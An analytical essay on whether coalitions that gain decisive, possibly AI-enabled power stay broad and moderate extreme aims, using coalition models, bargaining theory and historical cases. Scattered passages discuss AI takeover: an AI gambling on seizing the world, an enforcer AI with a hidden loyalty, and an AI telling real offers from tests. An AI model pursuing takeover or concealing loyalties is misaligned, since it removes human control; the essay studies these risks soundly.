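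The theory also explains why a small group of supporters may stay loyal to a greedy ruler. The *selectorate* is everyone who could become an essential supporter. If a ruler needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, a supporter who helps a challenger has about a 1% chance of being among the challenger's 10, so the ruler can keep most of the money. If the ruler needs 500 of the 1,000, that chance rises to about 50%, and the ruler has to offer supporters more.

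Rulers thus have a reason to depend on fewer people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when a mass uprising is the greater danger, and make their regimes more autocratic when the danger comes from elites. If a winner's machines could put down any uprising, only the danger from elites would remain, which would push the winner to rule with a smaller coalition.

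The 2003 book reported that governments with larger winning coalitions provide more public goods and are less corrupt. Nobody can count a ruler's essential supporters directly, so the four political scientists estimated coalition size with an index built from such things as whether the regime was military and how openly it chose its chief executive. These components overlap heavily with ordinary measures of democracy. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the book's method for separating coalition size from democracy was faulty, and that many of its results did not hold once the method was corrected. The four replied with new tests in which coalition size still mattered.

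The index also has only five levels, so it can't reliably distinguish a dictator who depends on 20 generals from one who depends on 200, though that difference could determine how narrow a winning coalition becomes. Evidence that elected governments provide more public goods than dictatorships is much stronger than evidence about the effect of coalition size alone.

### Coalitions that nobody dares to break

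The size principle doesn't account for what happens after the first expulsion. Two members of a winning trio might want to drop the third, but the weaker of the two has reason to hesitate, because it could be expelled next.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this question in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a coalition has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half of the coalition's total strength can expel the rest permanently and without any loss to itself. All members want the largest possible share of power and think ahead, and none can make a binding promise. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup that could expel the others gains by doing so.

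Take four members with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. It is easiest to start with the smaller groups.

- **Any two members** can't last, because the stronger has more than half of their combined strength and expels the weaker.
- **The 3, 4 and 5** have 12 in total, and none of them has more than 6. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would then be expelled as well, so it refuses. All three stay.
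- **All four** have 22. The 10 falls just short of half. The other three have 12, so they expel the 10 and then hold together.

The member with strength 10 could reach a majority by recruiting any one of the others, but it would then expel that partner, so none of them has reason to join it. Similarly, among the four powers from the earlier sections, with strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the three weaker ones expel the leader, and none of the three is strong enough to expel the other two.

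This is the best theoretical support for premise 4. Any two of the three survivors are strong enough to rule without the third, yet all three stay. The weaker of any two keeps the third as protection against the stronger, so the third's place doesn't depend on the others' loyalty or good character.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a similar point about conspiracies. If 60 people in a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the other 15. Anyone who joins the conspiracy therefore risks being shut out later by a smaller group within it, so each of the original 100 may prefer to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom considers this one reason a human group might not use a decisive advantage, and it would not apply to a single AI system with unified goals.

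In the model, Bostrom's unravelling would stop when the coalition reached a self-enforcing size. If members differ only slightly in strength, those sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on. A coalition of four would break up, because three of its members form a majority that would last. A coalition of seven would last, because a majority of it needs at least four members, and groups of four, five or six would themselves break up. A hundred people would therefore shrink to 63, and Bostrom's 60 would shrink to 31.

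No real conspirators would follow this rule exactly, but it shows how fragile such a balance could be. If one member of a coalition of 63 dies, the coalition is no longer stable, and the same is true of a coalition of three. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Rome together until Crassus died in battle in 53 BCE, and four years later the other two were at war. Other things had also changed by then. For example, Caesar's daughter, who was Pompey's wife, had died.

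### When one member grows faster

A coalition of three members with strengths 3, 4 and 5 lasts only while their relative strengths stay about the same. If all three double in strength, nothing changes. But if the strongest grows from 5 to 8, it outweighs the other two together and can expel them both. Uneven growth can therefore break up the coalition, even long after it wins.

The 5 needs to gain 40% on its partners to outweigh them. The table shows how long this takes.

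| The 5's yearly gain on its partners | Time until it can expel them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 34 years |
| 2% | 17 years |
| 5% | 7 years |
| 100% | 6 months |

A winner with decisive power might last far longer than a human lifetime, but ordinary differences between national growth rates would break the coalition within one lifetime. If one member's AI research accelerated sharply, the coalition might break within months.

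The weaker members can foresee this and still fail to prevent it. While the 5 is growing, the 3 and 4 together are strong enough to expel it, but the 4 would then expel the 3. The 3 therefore loses its place whether it helps the 4 or waits, though waiting delays the loss.

Some of the model's assumptions make coalitions look weaker than they are. For example, it assumes that expelling a member destroys nothing, though a real fight destroys things the winner wants. But when the third member's strength reaches 8, it has 53% of the coalition's total. If it values only its total amount of power, a fight would have to destroy almost half of everything to deter it from expelling the members with strengths 3 and 4. Members who place less value on extra power would be easier to deter, as the earlier comparison between a certain share and a risky coup showed.

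Real ruling groups also seem broader than the more pessimistic theories predict. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) review research that describes many dictatorships as a balance among factions that can't defeat one another, rather than as winner-take-all. Members of an oligarchy may prefer keeping their income to risking it in a challenge. In 2015 Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi reported that governments in 15 African countries, many of them autocratic, had given ethnic groups cabinet posts roughly in proportion to their populations. A cabinet post can provide a salary without much power, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers keep only the partners they need. However, all these governments faced possible coups and uprisings, which a holder of decisive power might not.

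### How dictators fall and how they escape

A ruler's partners can also expel the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik collected every case from 1946 to 2008 in which an authoritarian leader lost power by unconstitutional means. He could establish what had happened to 303 of those leaders.

| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Regime insiders forced the leader out | 205 |
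| A popular uprising | 32 |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 |
| Assassination | 20 |
| Foreign intervention | 16 |

So a dictator's partners are much more dangerous to him than the public is. The data leave out rulers who died in office or left according to the rules, and they don't show whether the insiders who took over shared power any better. Many of those insiders may not have been the dictator's partners. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz point out that coup data usually mix power struggles among leading officers with revolts by junior officers, who are outside the political elite.

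In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik distinguishes two kinds of dictatorship. In a *contested autocracy*, the ruler's allies can still threaten to remove him, which limits what he takes from them. An *established autocrat* has become so strong that his allies can no longer make that threat. A ruler becomes established by gradually taking more power. Svolik models this as a contest in which the allies' only deterrent is a coup, which might fail.

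A ruler can take most of his allies' power in small steps without any one step being worth a rebellion. Suppose a successful coup restores only what he has just taken, and a failed one leaves the allies with nothing. If their chance of success is 90%, they lose on average by rebelling over anything less than a tenth of what they have, so the ruler takes a tenth. That makes him stronger and lowers their chance to 80%, so he can then take a fifth of what remains. If their chance keeps falling by ten points each time, they have about 15% of their original power after five steps. Allies who foresaw the whole series would rebel at the start, but by then they have lost only a tenth and can't be sure he will want more.

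Svolik expects few leaders to gain full control, because each attempt risks provoking a coup. Those who succeed are very hard for their allies to remove. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. A ruler with decisive power and an army of machines wouldn't have to worry about invasions or uprisings. AI might also let a ruler's control continue after death, since the ruler could leave instructions with systems that don't die.

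Regular institutions can slow this process. Svolik argues that when a ruling committee has fixed members, meets on schedule and follows written procedures, a leader who bypasses it reveals that he is taking power. His allies also have less reason to launch a coup over a misunderstanding. But even when they can see him taking power, they still have to be strong enough to stop him. Chinese leadership politics became much more regular after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, but China still abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

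### Iran after the Shah

The coalition that overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979 narrowed in stages. Ayatollah Khomeini first appointed a liberal prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, who resigned that November after students seized the American embassy and Khomeini backed them. In June 1981 parliament, with Khomeini's approval, impeached and removed President Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, a layman who had won election with about three quarters of the vote. The government then crushed the People's Mojahedin, a left-wing Islamic group that had fought the Shah and was now fighting the new regime. The communist Tudeh party supported Khomeini throughout, but in 1983 the government banned it and arrested its leaders.

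Members of the model's coalition would have foreseen this. Tudeh, the communist party, should have protected the liberals as a counterweight to the clerics, but it saw the liberals as friends of America and was glad to see them go. Self-enforcing coalitions require members who understand their own position, and people often care more about old enmities.

Iran was also at war for most of this period, because Iraq invaded in September 1980, but facing a dangerous foreign enemy did not keep the coalition broad. Khomeini's followers evidently thought, correctly, that they could fight the war without the coalition's other members.

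South Africa was different. The African National Congress won almost 63% of the vote in 1994, enough to govern alone. But the parties had agreed in 1993, before the election, on an interim constitution that entitled every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats to cabinet posts. The National Party, which had run apartheid, took its posts and chose to leave two years later. The Inkatha Freedom Party stayed in the cabinet until 2004, long after the rule had expired.

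### Making the deal before anyone has won

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. While neither country knows which of them would gain a decisive advantage, both should prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on getting all of it. The paper compares such a deal to house insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck. The possible benefit of a deal shrinks as the uncertainty does, so the two sides should agree as early as they can.

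Suppose each side values a share of the world at its square root, so that a quarter is half as good as the whole. If each has a 50% chance of winning everything, a guaranteed quarter is as good as the gamble. Those two quarters add up to half the world, and sharing the other half would make both sides better off than gambling. If one side's chance rises to 90%, it wants at least 81% and its rival will settle for 1%, which leaves 18% to bargain over. At 99%, about 2% is left.

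An early deal then has to survive until one side knows it has won and would rather have everything. Forethought and finm think that treaties between great powers would probably need AI to monitor and enforce them. They also worry that people could commit themselves to enormously important terms before understanding them. Their proposed safeguards include limits on how much anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived. But a cancellation clause is risky here because the winner will have the strongest motive to judge the deal misconceived.

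### Keys, inspectors and shared growth

Members can make a promise last by ensuring that none of them can act alone. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer both turned their keys. The members of an AI project could similarly split the code that unlocks its most capable model, so that three out of five governments had to approve each use. This reassures weaker partners only while the stronger one can't bypass the arrangement, as with the limits on American power that Ikenberry described. A government with the computers on its territory could seize them and train a model without the lock.

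Members could notice a breach early by inspecting one another's chips and training runs, since data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. But inspection wouldn't help the 3, which already knows the 5 is growing and still can't safely help expel it.

A more direct remedy is to share the growth. If the members divide all new chips and factories in the ratio 3:4:5, their coalition could become a thousand times stronger without any member gaining a majority. A member that cheated would have to gain at least 40% on the others before it could expel them, and good inspectors should notice long before then. The fastest-growing member has the least reason to sign such an agreement, which is another reason to sign it before anyone knows which member will grow fastest.

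The satellite organisation Intelsat came close to this. When it began in 1964, the United States had about 61% of the votes, although important decisions also needed some support from other members. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped every member's share at 40%. The United States therefore accepted less control over an organisation it had largely built, but control of satellite telephone calls would never have let it rule the other members.

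### Several democracies or one

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that a group of democracies should build superintelligent AI together rather than leave it to the United States alone. He reasoned that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to all do so. He also argued that several governments writing the AI's basic principles together would be less likely to make it loyal to one head of state. MacAskill considers this approach safer than a purely American project, though not necessarily ideal.

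How much safer a coalition is depends on what it takes to capture the project. Suppose five members each independently have a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian.

| Who has to turn authoritarian for the project to be captured | Chance |
|---|---|
| All five members | 0.03% |
| At least three | 6% |
| The one that hosts the computers | 20% |
| Any one of them | 67% |

With majority control, the five-country project is much safer than a single-country project, which has a 20% risk. If the host can take over on its own, the other four members add no protection. If every member has a full copy of the AI and one copy is enough to seize power, adding members increases the risk.

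The risks also aren't independent, because democracies tend to fail in waves, as they did in Europe between the world wars. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of turning authoritarian in a bad period and a 10% chance otherwise, and the chance of a bad period is one in five. Each country's overall risk is still 20%, but the chance that at least three of the five turn authoritarian rises from 6% to 14%. Majority control still helps, though less than MacAskill's argument suggests at first. His argument also covers only governments that turn authoritarian. Five healthy democracies could grow at different rates, and the strongest could push the others aside with its voters' approval.

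### An AI that enforces the treaty

Members could also build an AI system to enforce their agreement. In the model, it would be an extra member that always sides with whoever is under attack. When the 5 has grown to 8 and faces the 3 and 4, an enforcer with a strength of 2 gives their side 9 against 8, and the coalition survives. The enforcer would have to grow along with the strongest member. If it became stronger than all the members combined, it would be a singleton itself, and the outcome would depend on how its designers had built it.

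OscarD, a commenter on the essay by Forethought and finm, suggests that the United States and China jointly build one superintelligence and give each country some influence over its decisions. They might also agree on how it should reflect on moral questions, then let it decide. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would favour its own system, so both could expect to gain. A shared superintelligence would enforce the bargain by carrying it out, while two separate powers might threaten each other forever.

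Such a system could keep an agreement in force much longer than any court or parliament has. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that institutions run by advanced AI could keep to a fixed set of aims for millions of years, partly by storing many copies of those aims and correcting any errors. This would solve the problem of uneven growth, but it would also preserve a bad treaty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, therefore suggests that the parties agree only on general principles and leave wiser people to interpret them later. The parties would lose some protection this way, because whoever interprets the principles has power over everyone else.

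The parties also have to trust the enforcer before they give it any strength. Each government would want to inspect the enforcer's training and would worry that the other had given it a hidden loyalty. An enforcer that secretly served the 8 would turn a contest of 9 against 8 into one of 10 against 7.

An AI might have aims of its own. MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. An AI that values every dollar equally and has a 50% chance of seizing the world would want half the world's wealth to give up the attempt. A risk-averse one might settle for very little if it believed that people would pay. It currently has little reason to believe that, because an AI can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to it and may not be able to tell a real offer from a test.

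Michael Dickens, also responding to Forethought and finm, objects to the order of these plans. If the United States and China can cooperate well enough to build a superintelligence together, he would rather they agree not to build one until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. In the model, such an agreement would also keep any member from suddenly outgrowing the rest, though it would need the same inspectors and some penalty for cheating.

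## Whether a coalition moderates extreme values

According to premise 5, a coalition that stays broad after it wins will use its power to pursue milder values than a ruthless loner would, because its members dilute one another's extreme aims. Dilution can mean several things, some of which protect people much better than others.

### What it means to dilute an extreme aim

Suppose ten equal partners win decisive power together. One of them is a religious movement that wants to convert everyone on Earth and execute anyone who refuses. The other nine could dilute this aim in three ways:

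- **A smaller share.** The movement gets a tenth of the world and does as it likes there.
- **A middle policy.** All ten apply one policy everywhere, somewhere between what the movement wants and what the others want. They might make its religion official and tax unbelievers more heavily.
- **A veto on the worst acts.** The movement can preach wherever it likes, but the others don't let it execute anyone.

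If the ten had fought instead of sharing power, each might have had a one in ten chance of winning everything. Sharing replaces a one in ten chance of executions everywhere with certain executions in a tenth of the world, so the expected number of victims stays the same. This does rule out executions everywhere, but to lower the expected number, the partners have to change what the movement does with its share.

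### Votes and vetoes

Majority rule tends to produce a middle policy when members disagree about how much of something to do. Suppose five members want to spend 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% of their budget on weapons, and each prefers amounts closer to its own favourite. Then 20% beats any other amount in a head-to-head vote, because three members want at least that much and three want at most that much. The member who wants 90% has no more influence than if it had wanted 21%. If the five averaged their wishes instead, they would spend 36%, and the member who wants 90% could raise the average by claiming to want more.

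The member in the middle can be an extremist too. If three of the five want 90%, they get 90%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that a majority can also forbid things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries have outlawed them, although someone who thinks only pleasure matters might consider them the best things to spend money on.

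Unanimity gives every member a veto, so any member can block a new act it can't tolerate. But a veto also protects existing practices. If the religious movement was executing people before it joined, it can veto a ban. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could block everything parliament was doing, and Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. The effect of a veto therefore depends on what happens when the members fail to agree, which bargaining theorists call the *disagreement point*.

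### Bargaining over one unit of resources

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict what two bargainers will agree on. Each party's gain from a deal is how much better off it would be than at the disagreement point. The *Nash bargain* is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

Suppose two parties divide one unit of resources. One of them values resources linearly, so twice as much is always twice as good. It might want to fill the universe with temples. The other party's utility is the square root of its share, so a quarter is already half as good as the whole. It might want a comfortable life for its own people. If talks fail, neither gets anything. When the linear party's share is *x*, the product of the gains is

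*x* × √(1 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* is two thirds. The linear party does better because the other party gets most of what it wants from its first small share, so it has more reason to settle. One third of the resources gives it 58% of the satisfaction it would get from the whole.

If the linear party could secure 0.4 by itself and the other party nothing, the product becomes

(*x* − 0.4) × √(1 − *x*)

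and the linear party gets 0.8. In general, it gets what it could secure alone plus two thirds of the rest. The table adds the case in which the other party has the strong position.

| If talks fail | Linear party's share | Other party's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | 67% | 33% |
| The linear party gets 0.4 | 80% | 20% |
| The other party gets 0.4 | 32% | 68% |

Insatiable aims and strong outside options therefore make a member's values harder to dilute. A contender that could take nearly everything alone will also get nearly everything in a bargain, so premise 5 offers the least protection when one member has almost won without the others.

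Adding members to a coalition helps moderate extreme values. If nobody gets anything without a deal, a party with linear utility gets 67% when it bargains with one party with square-root utility, and 18% when it bargains with nine. Even then, it gets twice as much as each of the others.

Members may also become harder to satisfy as they get richer. Forethought points out that people who bargain today might be content with ordinary comforts. Once everyone has those, the remaining wants may be ones that no amount can satisfy, such as more copies of oneself or more land for one's own culture. If a coalition puts off bargaining until after it wins, its members could be less willing to compromise.

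### Trade between different moralities

A bargain can also cover what the parties do with their resources. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that people with different moral views all think make the world better. In the ten-partner example, the other nine may care much more about stopping the executions than the movement cares about carrying them out. They could offer the movement more land or money to give up the executions, which their voting rules don't let them veto.

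*Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical case of this on a much larger scale, in which most people want a pleasant human society in our own galaxy and have little interest in the others, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others value mainly wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

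Forethought admits that these deals work badly between parties with insatiable and very specific aims. Two people who each want to devote the universe to their own god have little to trade, even though their values look similar. Either could trade more easily with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Even if he pays, he will think the world is worse than it would have been without her. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the harm could outweigh a lot of good done elsewhere. Decent people are probably less willing to make such threats, so they would tend to lose resources to those who do. The religious movement could also use threats. Once it learns that its partners will pay to prevent executions, it gains by planning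 more of them. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Another kind of deal suits insatiable parties better. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that when two such parties trade, even a nearly perfect compromise only doubles what each gets. Many parties that share a weak interest can do far better.

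Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about. They also all value new civilisations of happy people, but a thousand times less. Without an agreement, everyone makes simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is worth a thousand galaxies of simulations to them.

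This may be the best argument for premise 5. The members give up the aims that divide them for one they share because each gets more of what it wants that way, so none of them has to become less selfish.

However, the number of members has to exceed the ratio between the two values. In this example, the deal becomes worthwhile at a thousand people. If only five governments hold power, each has to value the shared aim more than a fifth as much as its favourite one.

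Each person would also prefer to keep making simulations while everyone else switches. Forethought found this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to solve with voluntary contracts, even assuming superintelligent AI, and therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people. The deal also depends on whether people would spend more on moral causes if their money did more good. Some might spend a fixed fraction of their income regardless.

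The shared aim could also be bad. If most members of a coalition mildly dislike the same minority, each might be unwilling to persecute it on their own, but they could all agree to contribute a little to doing so together.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how many *powerholders*, meaning people who share control of the future, would give the best results. It starts with three types:

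- *Bodhisattvas*, named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping all beings, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing lives.
- *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched empty space.
- *Easygoers* are satisfied with a good life nearby and don't compete for distant galaxies.

If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals have equal wealth, the bodhisattvas end up with *B* ÷ (*B* + *R*) of the distant resources. The essay treats this fraction as the share of possible value that the world achieves. It then adds *destroyers*, any one of whom ruins everything, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space.

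The table shows the expected result if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and one in 100,000 is a destroyer. The destroyer rate is an illustrative value from the range given in the essay.

| Powerholders | Value achieved without destroyers | Value achieved with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
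| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost none |

Each person added to a small group is another chance of finding a bodhisattva, but once the group has plenty of them, each extra person mainly adds a chance of disaster. Based on several such considerations, the essay puts the best number of people between about 10,000 and a million. The author suspects the true figure is higher, partly because the calculation leaves out how unfair concentrated power is and what kind of people tend to seize it.

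The essay says these numbers are guesses, and its estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. It also says that one person probably couldn't destroy everything, and without that possibility there is little reason to limit the number.

The essay also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Officials of one party or employees of one company are much more alike, so a thousand of them may provide only a few independent chances. Counting the governments in a coalition is an equally poor guide, since five dictatorships might bring only five people into the decision.

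Forethought adds that powerholders may think better about their values if they have to argue with equals. A lone dictator can surround himself with people who agree with him. Ten to a hundred powerholders are enough for most of this benefit, provided they talk to one another.

### When discussion makes a group more extreme

Arguing with equals doesn't always moderate people. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes *group polarization*, in which people who discuss a question tend to end up further in the direction they already leaned. Opponents of the minimum wage, for example, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other.

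In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, members of a group rate how likely a product is to sell well, from 0 (impossible) to 8 (certain). A group whose median rating is 6 before discussion will usually settle on 7, and one whose median is 3 will usually settle on 2. Even US federal judges are susceptible to this shift toward extremes.

One explanation is that a group with a shared leaning hears more arguments for that side. Members also want the others to see them as committed, and they become more confident when others agree. Sunstein adds in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) that members who dislike the new direction may leave, which makes the remaining group even more extreme. A coalition that can expel its doubters could speed this up.

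Group polarization depends on members leaning the same way, so a broad coalition should be less prone to it on questions that divide its members. If half of them favour free markets and half oppose them, discussion has no shared leaning to strengthen. But members of a coalition formed to defeat an enemy all lean against that enemy, so even if they disagree about religion and economics, they could still talk one another into treating the losers more harshly.

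Whether a group moves to extremes also depends on how it holds its discussions. The political scientist James Fishkin runs *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens gets balanced information and talks in small groups with a moderator. These groups don't consistently move to extremes. A coalition could copy this format, but only if its leaders wanted balanced information about the people they had just defeated.

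### Partners who trade favours

Coalitions can also do extreme things that few of their members want. In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder (1991) examined Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why industrial great powers have so often expanded until they provoked enemies they couldn't beat. Snyder blamed coalitions of groups with narrow interests in conquest, arms or protection from foreign trade. These groups *logroll*, each supporting the others' projects in return for support for its own. In Snyder's account, the whole coalition ends up backing expansion even if it isn't every member's first choice.

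Germany before 1914 is the standard example. Large landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, which hurt Russia. Steel companies and the navy wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain. The army planned to win a war by attacking France first. A landowner might have preferred tariffs without a naval race, but he couldn't get them without the votes of people who wanted battleships.

A small calculation shows why such a coalition can be worse than one group ruling alone. Suppose a country has twelve groups, and each has a project that would bring it 10 and cost every group, including itself, 2. Each project therefore costs 24 in total and brings in 10. The table shows what happens when the groups in power carry out all their own projects.

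| Groups in power | Result for each of them | Result for each group outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | −2 |
| 3 | +4 | −6 |
| 4 | +2 | −8 |
| 6 | −2 | −12 |

People outside the coalition suffer three times as much when three groups hold power as when one does, because the coalition adds its members' demands together instead of averaging them. With six groups in power, the trade harms even the members, who would do better to cancel every project. In this example, a coalition becomes milder only after it includes enough of the people its policies harm.

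Even then, members may not see the harm the policies do. Snyder argues that the German coalition and others like it justified their projects by claiming that only expansion could make their countries safe. Many people came to believe this and kept believing it after expansion had plainly made them less safe. He thought that democracies and states with unified leadership were less prone to this problem than governments divided among narrow interests.

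Five countries is a small sample, and historians disagree about how much foreign threats contributed to each case. A lone ruler can also be far more destructive than a logrolling coalition, as Hitler was. But Snyder's cases are enough to show that having several interests in power doesn't guarantee a moderate policy.

### When one partner predicts better

A coalition can also start evenly balanced and agree to terms that later destroy that balance. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied what happens when people with different beliefs build a machine to act for all of them.

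In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake they haven't seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

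Critch and Russell prove that this is a general feature of efficient deals, meaning deals that nobody could improve for one party without making another expect less. The machine has to give each party's interests a weight proportional to

starting weight × probability the party had given to what then happened

Weights stay fixed only if the parties hold the same beliefs, and small differences in belief can shift them a great deal over time. Suppose two partners start with equal weights, and each year one assigns a probability of 60% to what actually happens while the other assigns 50%. The better forecaster has 86% of the weight after ten years and 97% after twenty.

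The mathematics doesn't link good forecasting to good values. If a partner with extreme aims understands the world better than its idealistic allies, control gradually shifts to it under an efficient deal. The allies would have agreed to this willingly, because each expected its own forecasts to be the most accurate.

A coalition doesn't have to make such a deal. Partners who fear losing everything have less interest in betting. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of the colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, so they would split the cake. Partners could also share their evidence until their beliefs agreed, or guarantee each member a minimum weight and accept some inefficiency. The loser may also refuse to honour the bet, if it still has the power to refuse.

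Critch and Russell meant their result to encourage cooperation. Countries that disagree about the future may find a shared AI system more attractive, and so have less reason to race, if its design lets each of them expect to benefit from being right. This feature makes a coalition easier to form, but it can also concentrate influence later.

### Agents that want only to grow

All these forms of moderation depend on members accepting less than everything. Some writers on the long-term future imagine agents that wouldn't, and call them *locusts*. A locust wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Forethought gives locusts as an example of destroyers.

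An AI that wants to make paperclips would be a better neighbour than a locust. If it raced a human civilisation across space, both might burn most of their fuel to get ahead and have less left for their own purposes, so both would gain by agreeing to slow down. A locust wouldn't gain, because burning a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner is what it wants. There may be no deal that both it and its neighbours prefer to fighting. A weak locust might accept a truce, but it would use the time to grow.

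Only a veto enforced from outside can dilute a pure locust, which means others have to prevent anyone from creating it or keep it too small to matter. A broad coalition is well placed to do this because even its selfish members lose if a locust wins. But the members would need to watch what everyone builds and decide which aims to forbid, and some might use those powers against ordinary rivals.

Nobody has seen a pure locust, and it isn't certain that one could win. Whether it could depends on how much speed an agent can gain by wasting resources, and on whether defenders in space have an advantage over attackers. It is easier to imagine a partial locust, such as a company or state that values growth a little more than its partners do. The partners can bargain with it, but if it reinvests more of its share than they do, it will become stronger each year and its outside option will improve.

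### Those with nothing to offer

Compromise protects people who can help or harm the other members. It can fail completely for everyone else.

In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and for new claims in Africa. No African ruler took part. The governments moderated their rivalry with one another and promised to protect the welfare of Africans. Around the same time, they recognised King Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo, partly as a compromise, since he was too weak to threaten them and each great power preferred him to a stronger rival. His weakness gave them no reason to expect him to treat the Congolese well. His agents then took hostages and killed people to force villages to collect rubber, and historians' estimates of the deaths caused by his rule run into the millions.

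Animals are in a worse position because they can't protest, revolt or join another side, but they can still benefit if a member of the coalition cares about them. Suppose one member has 5% of all resources, and farming without cruelty would use 2% of the others' resources. The member could fully compensate the others with 38% of its own. Forethought makes a similar argument about conscious computer programs, whose welfare a minority might be able to improve using few resources. Tomasik (2013) suggests in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that people who want to reduce suffering could gain by compromising with others instead of fighting for total control.

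This protection depends on how much wealth the advocates have and are willing to spend. It also requires them to pay other people to stop doing harm, which invites threats like the one Alice made to Bob. If no member cares about a particular kind of creature, no bargain will include it.

Future people have advocates too, because most people care about their children and grandchildren. But an agreement about the whole future could bind people for millions of years, and few voters think much about anyone that far ahead. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them. A coalition could give such an office a veto, but its present members would have to agree to limit their own power for the benefit of people who could never repay them.

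People with power today might protect themselves by making a bargain before they lose it. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that an agent can resemble a coalition that keeps its promises to weaker members. As it becomes richer and more capable, keeping those promises takes a smaller share of its resources. He compares this to an adult who honours the wishes of a younger self. Ivan Vendrov replies that the Persian and Roman empires often let conquered peoples who surrendered keep their religions and customs. But he sees no guarantee that a coalition of superintelligent AI systems would respect human values any more than people respect the values of ants. Ngo describes his idea as speculative. Even if he is right, it helps only those who had something to bargain with at the start, which excludes animals and future people.

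### Compromise with unusually good values

A coalition dilutes good aims in the same way it dilutes bad ones. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could stop them from importing slaves. The other delegates agreed to forbid Congress from banning the trade before 1808. The southern delegates could bargain because their states were able to stay out, while the enslaved people had no vote. People who wanted to end slavery immediately were a small minority, and many of their contemporaries considered them fanatics.

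The bodhisattvas in Forethought's essay would be in a similar position. Their aim could use the resources of every galaxy, and most people wouldn't share it. Someone who believed in that aim would want the coalition to include the bodhisattvas but weaken their aim as little as possible.

That doesn't give people with unusually good values a reason to fight alone. MacAskill (2025) sees no reason in *Better Futures* to think that being right about morality helps anyone win by force. If these people hold 1% of the world's power, they might have a 1% chance of winning everything by fighting, or a guaranteed 1% share. For someone who values resources linearly, the two options are equally good on average, and the guaranteed share also allows trade.

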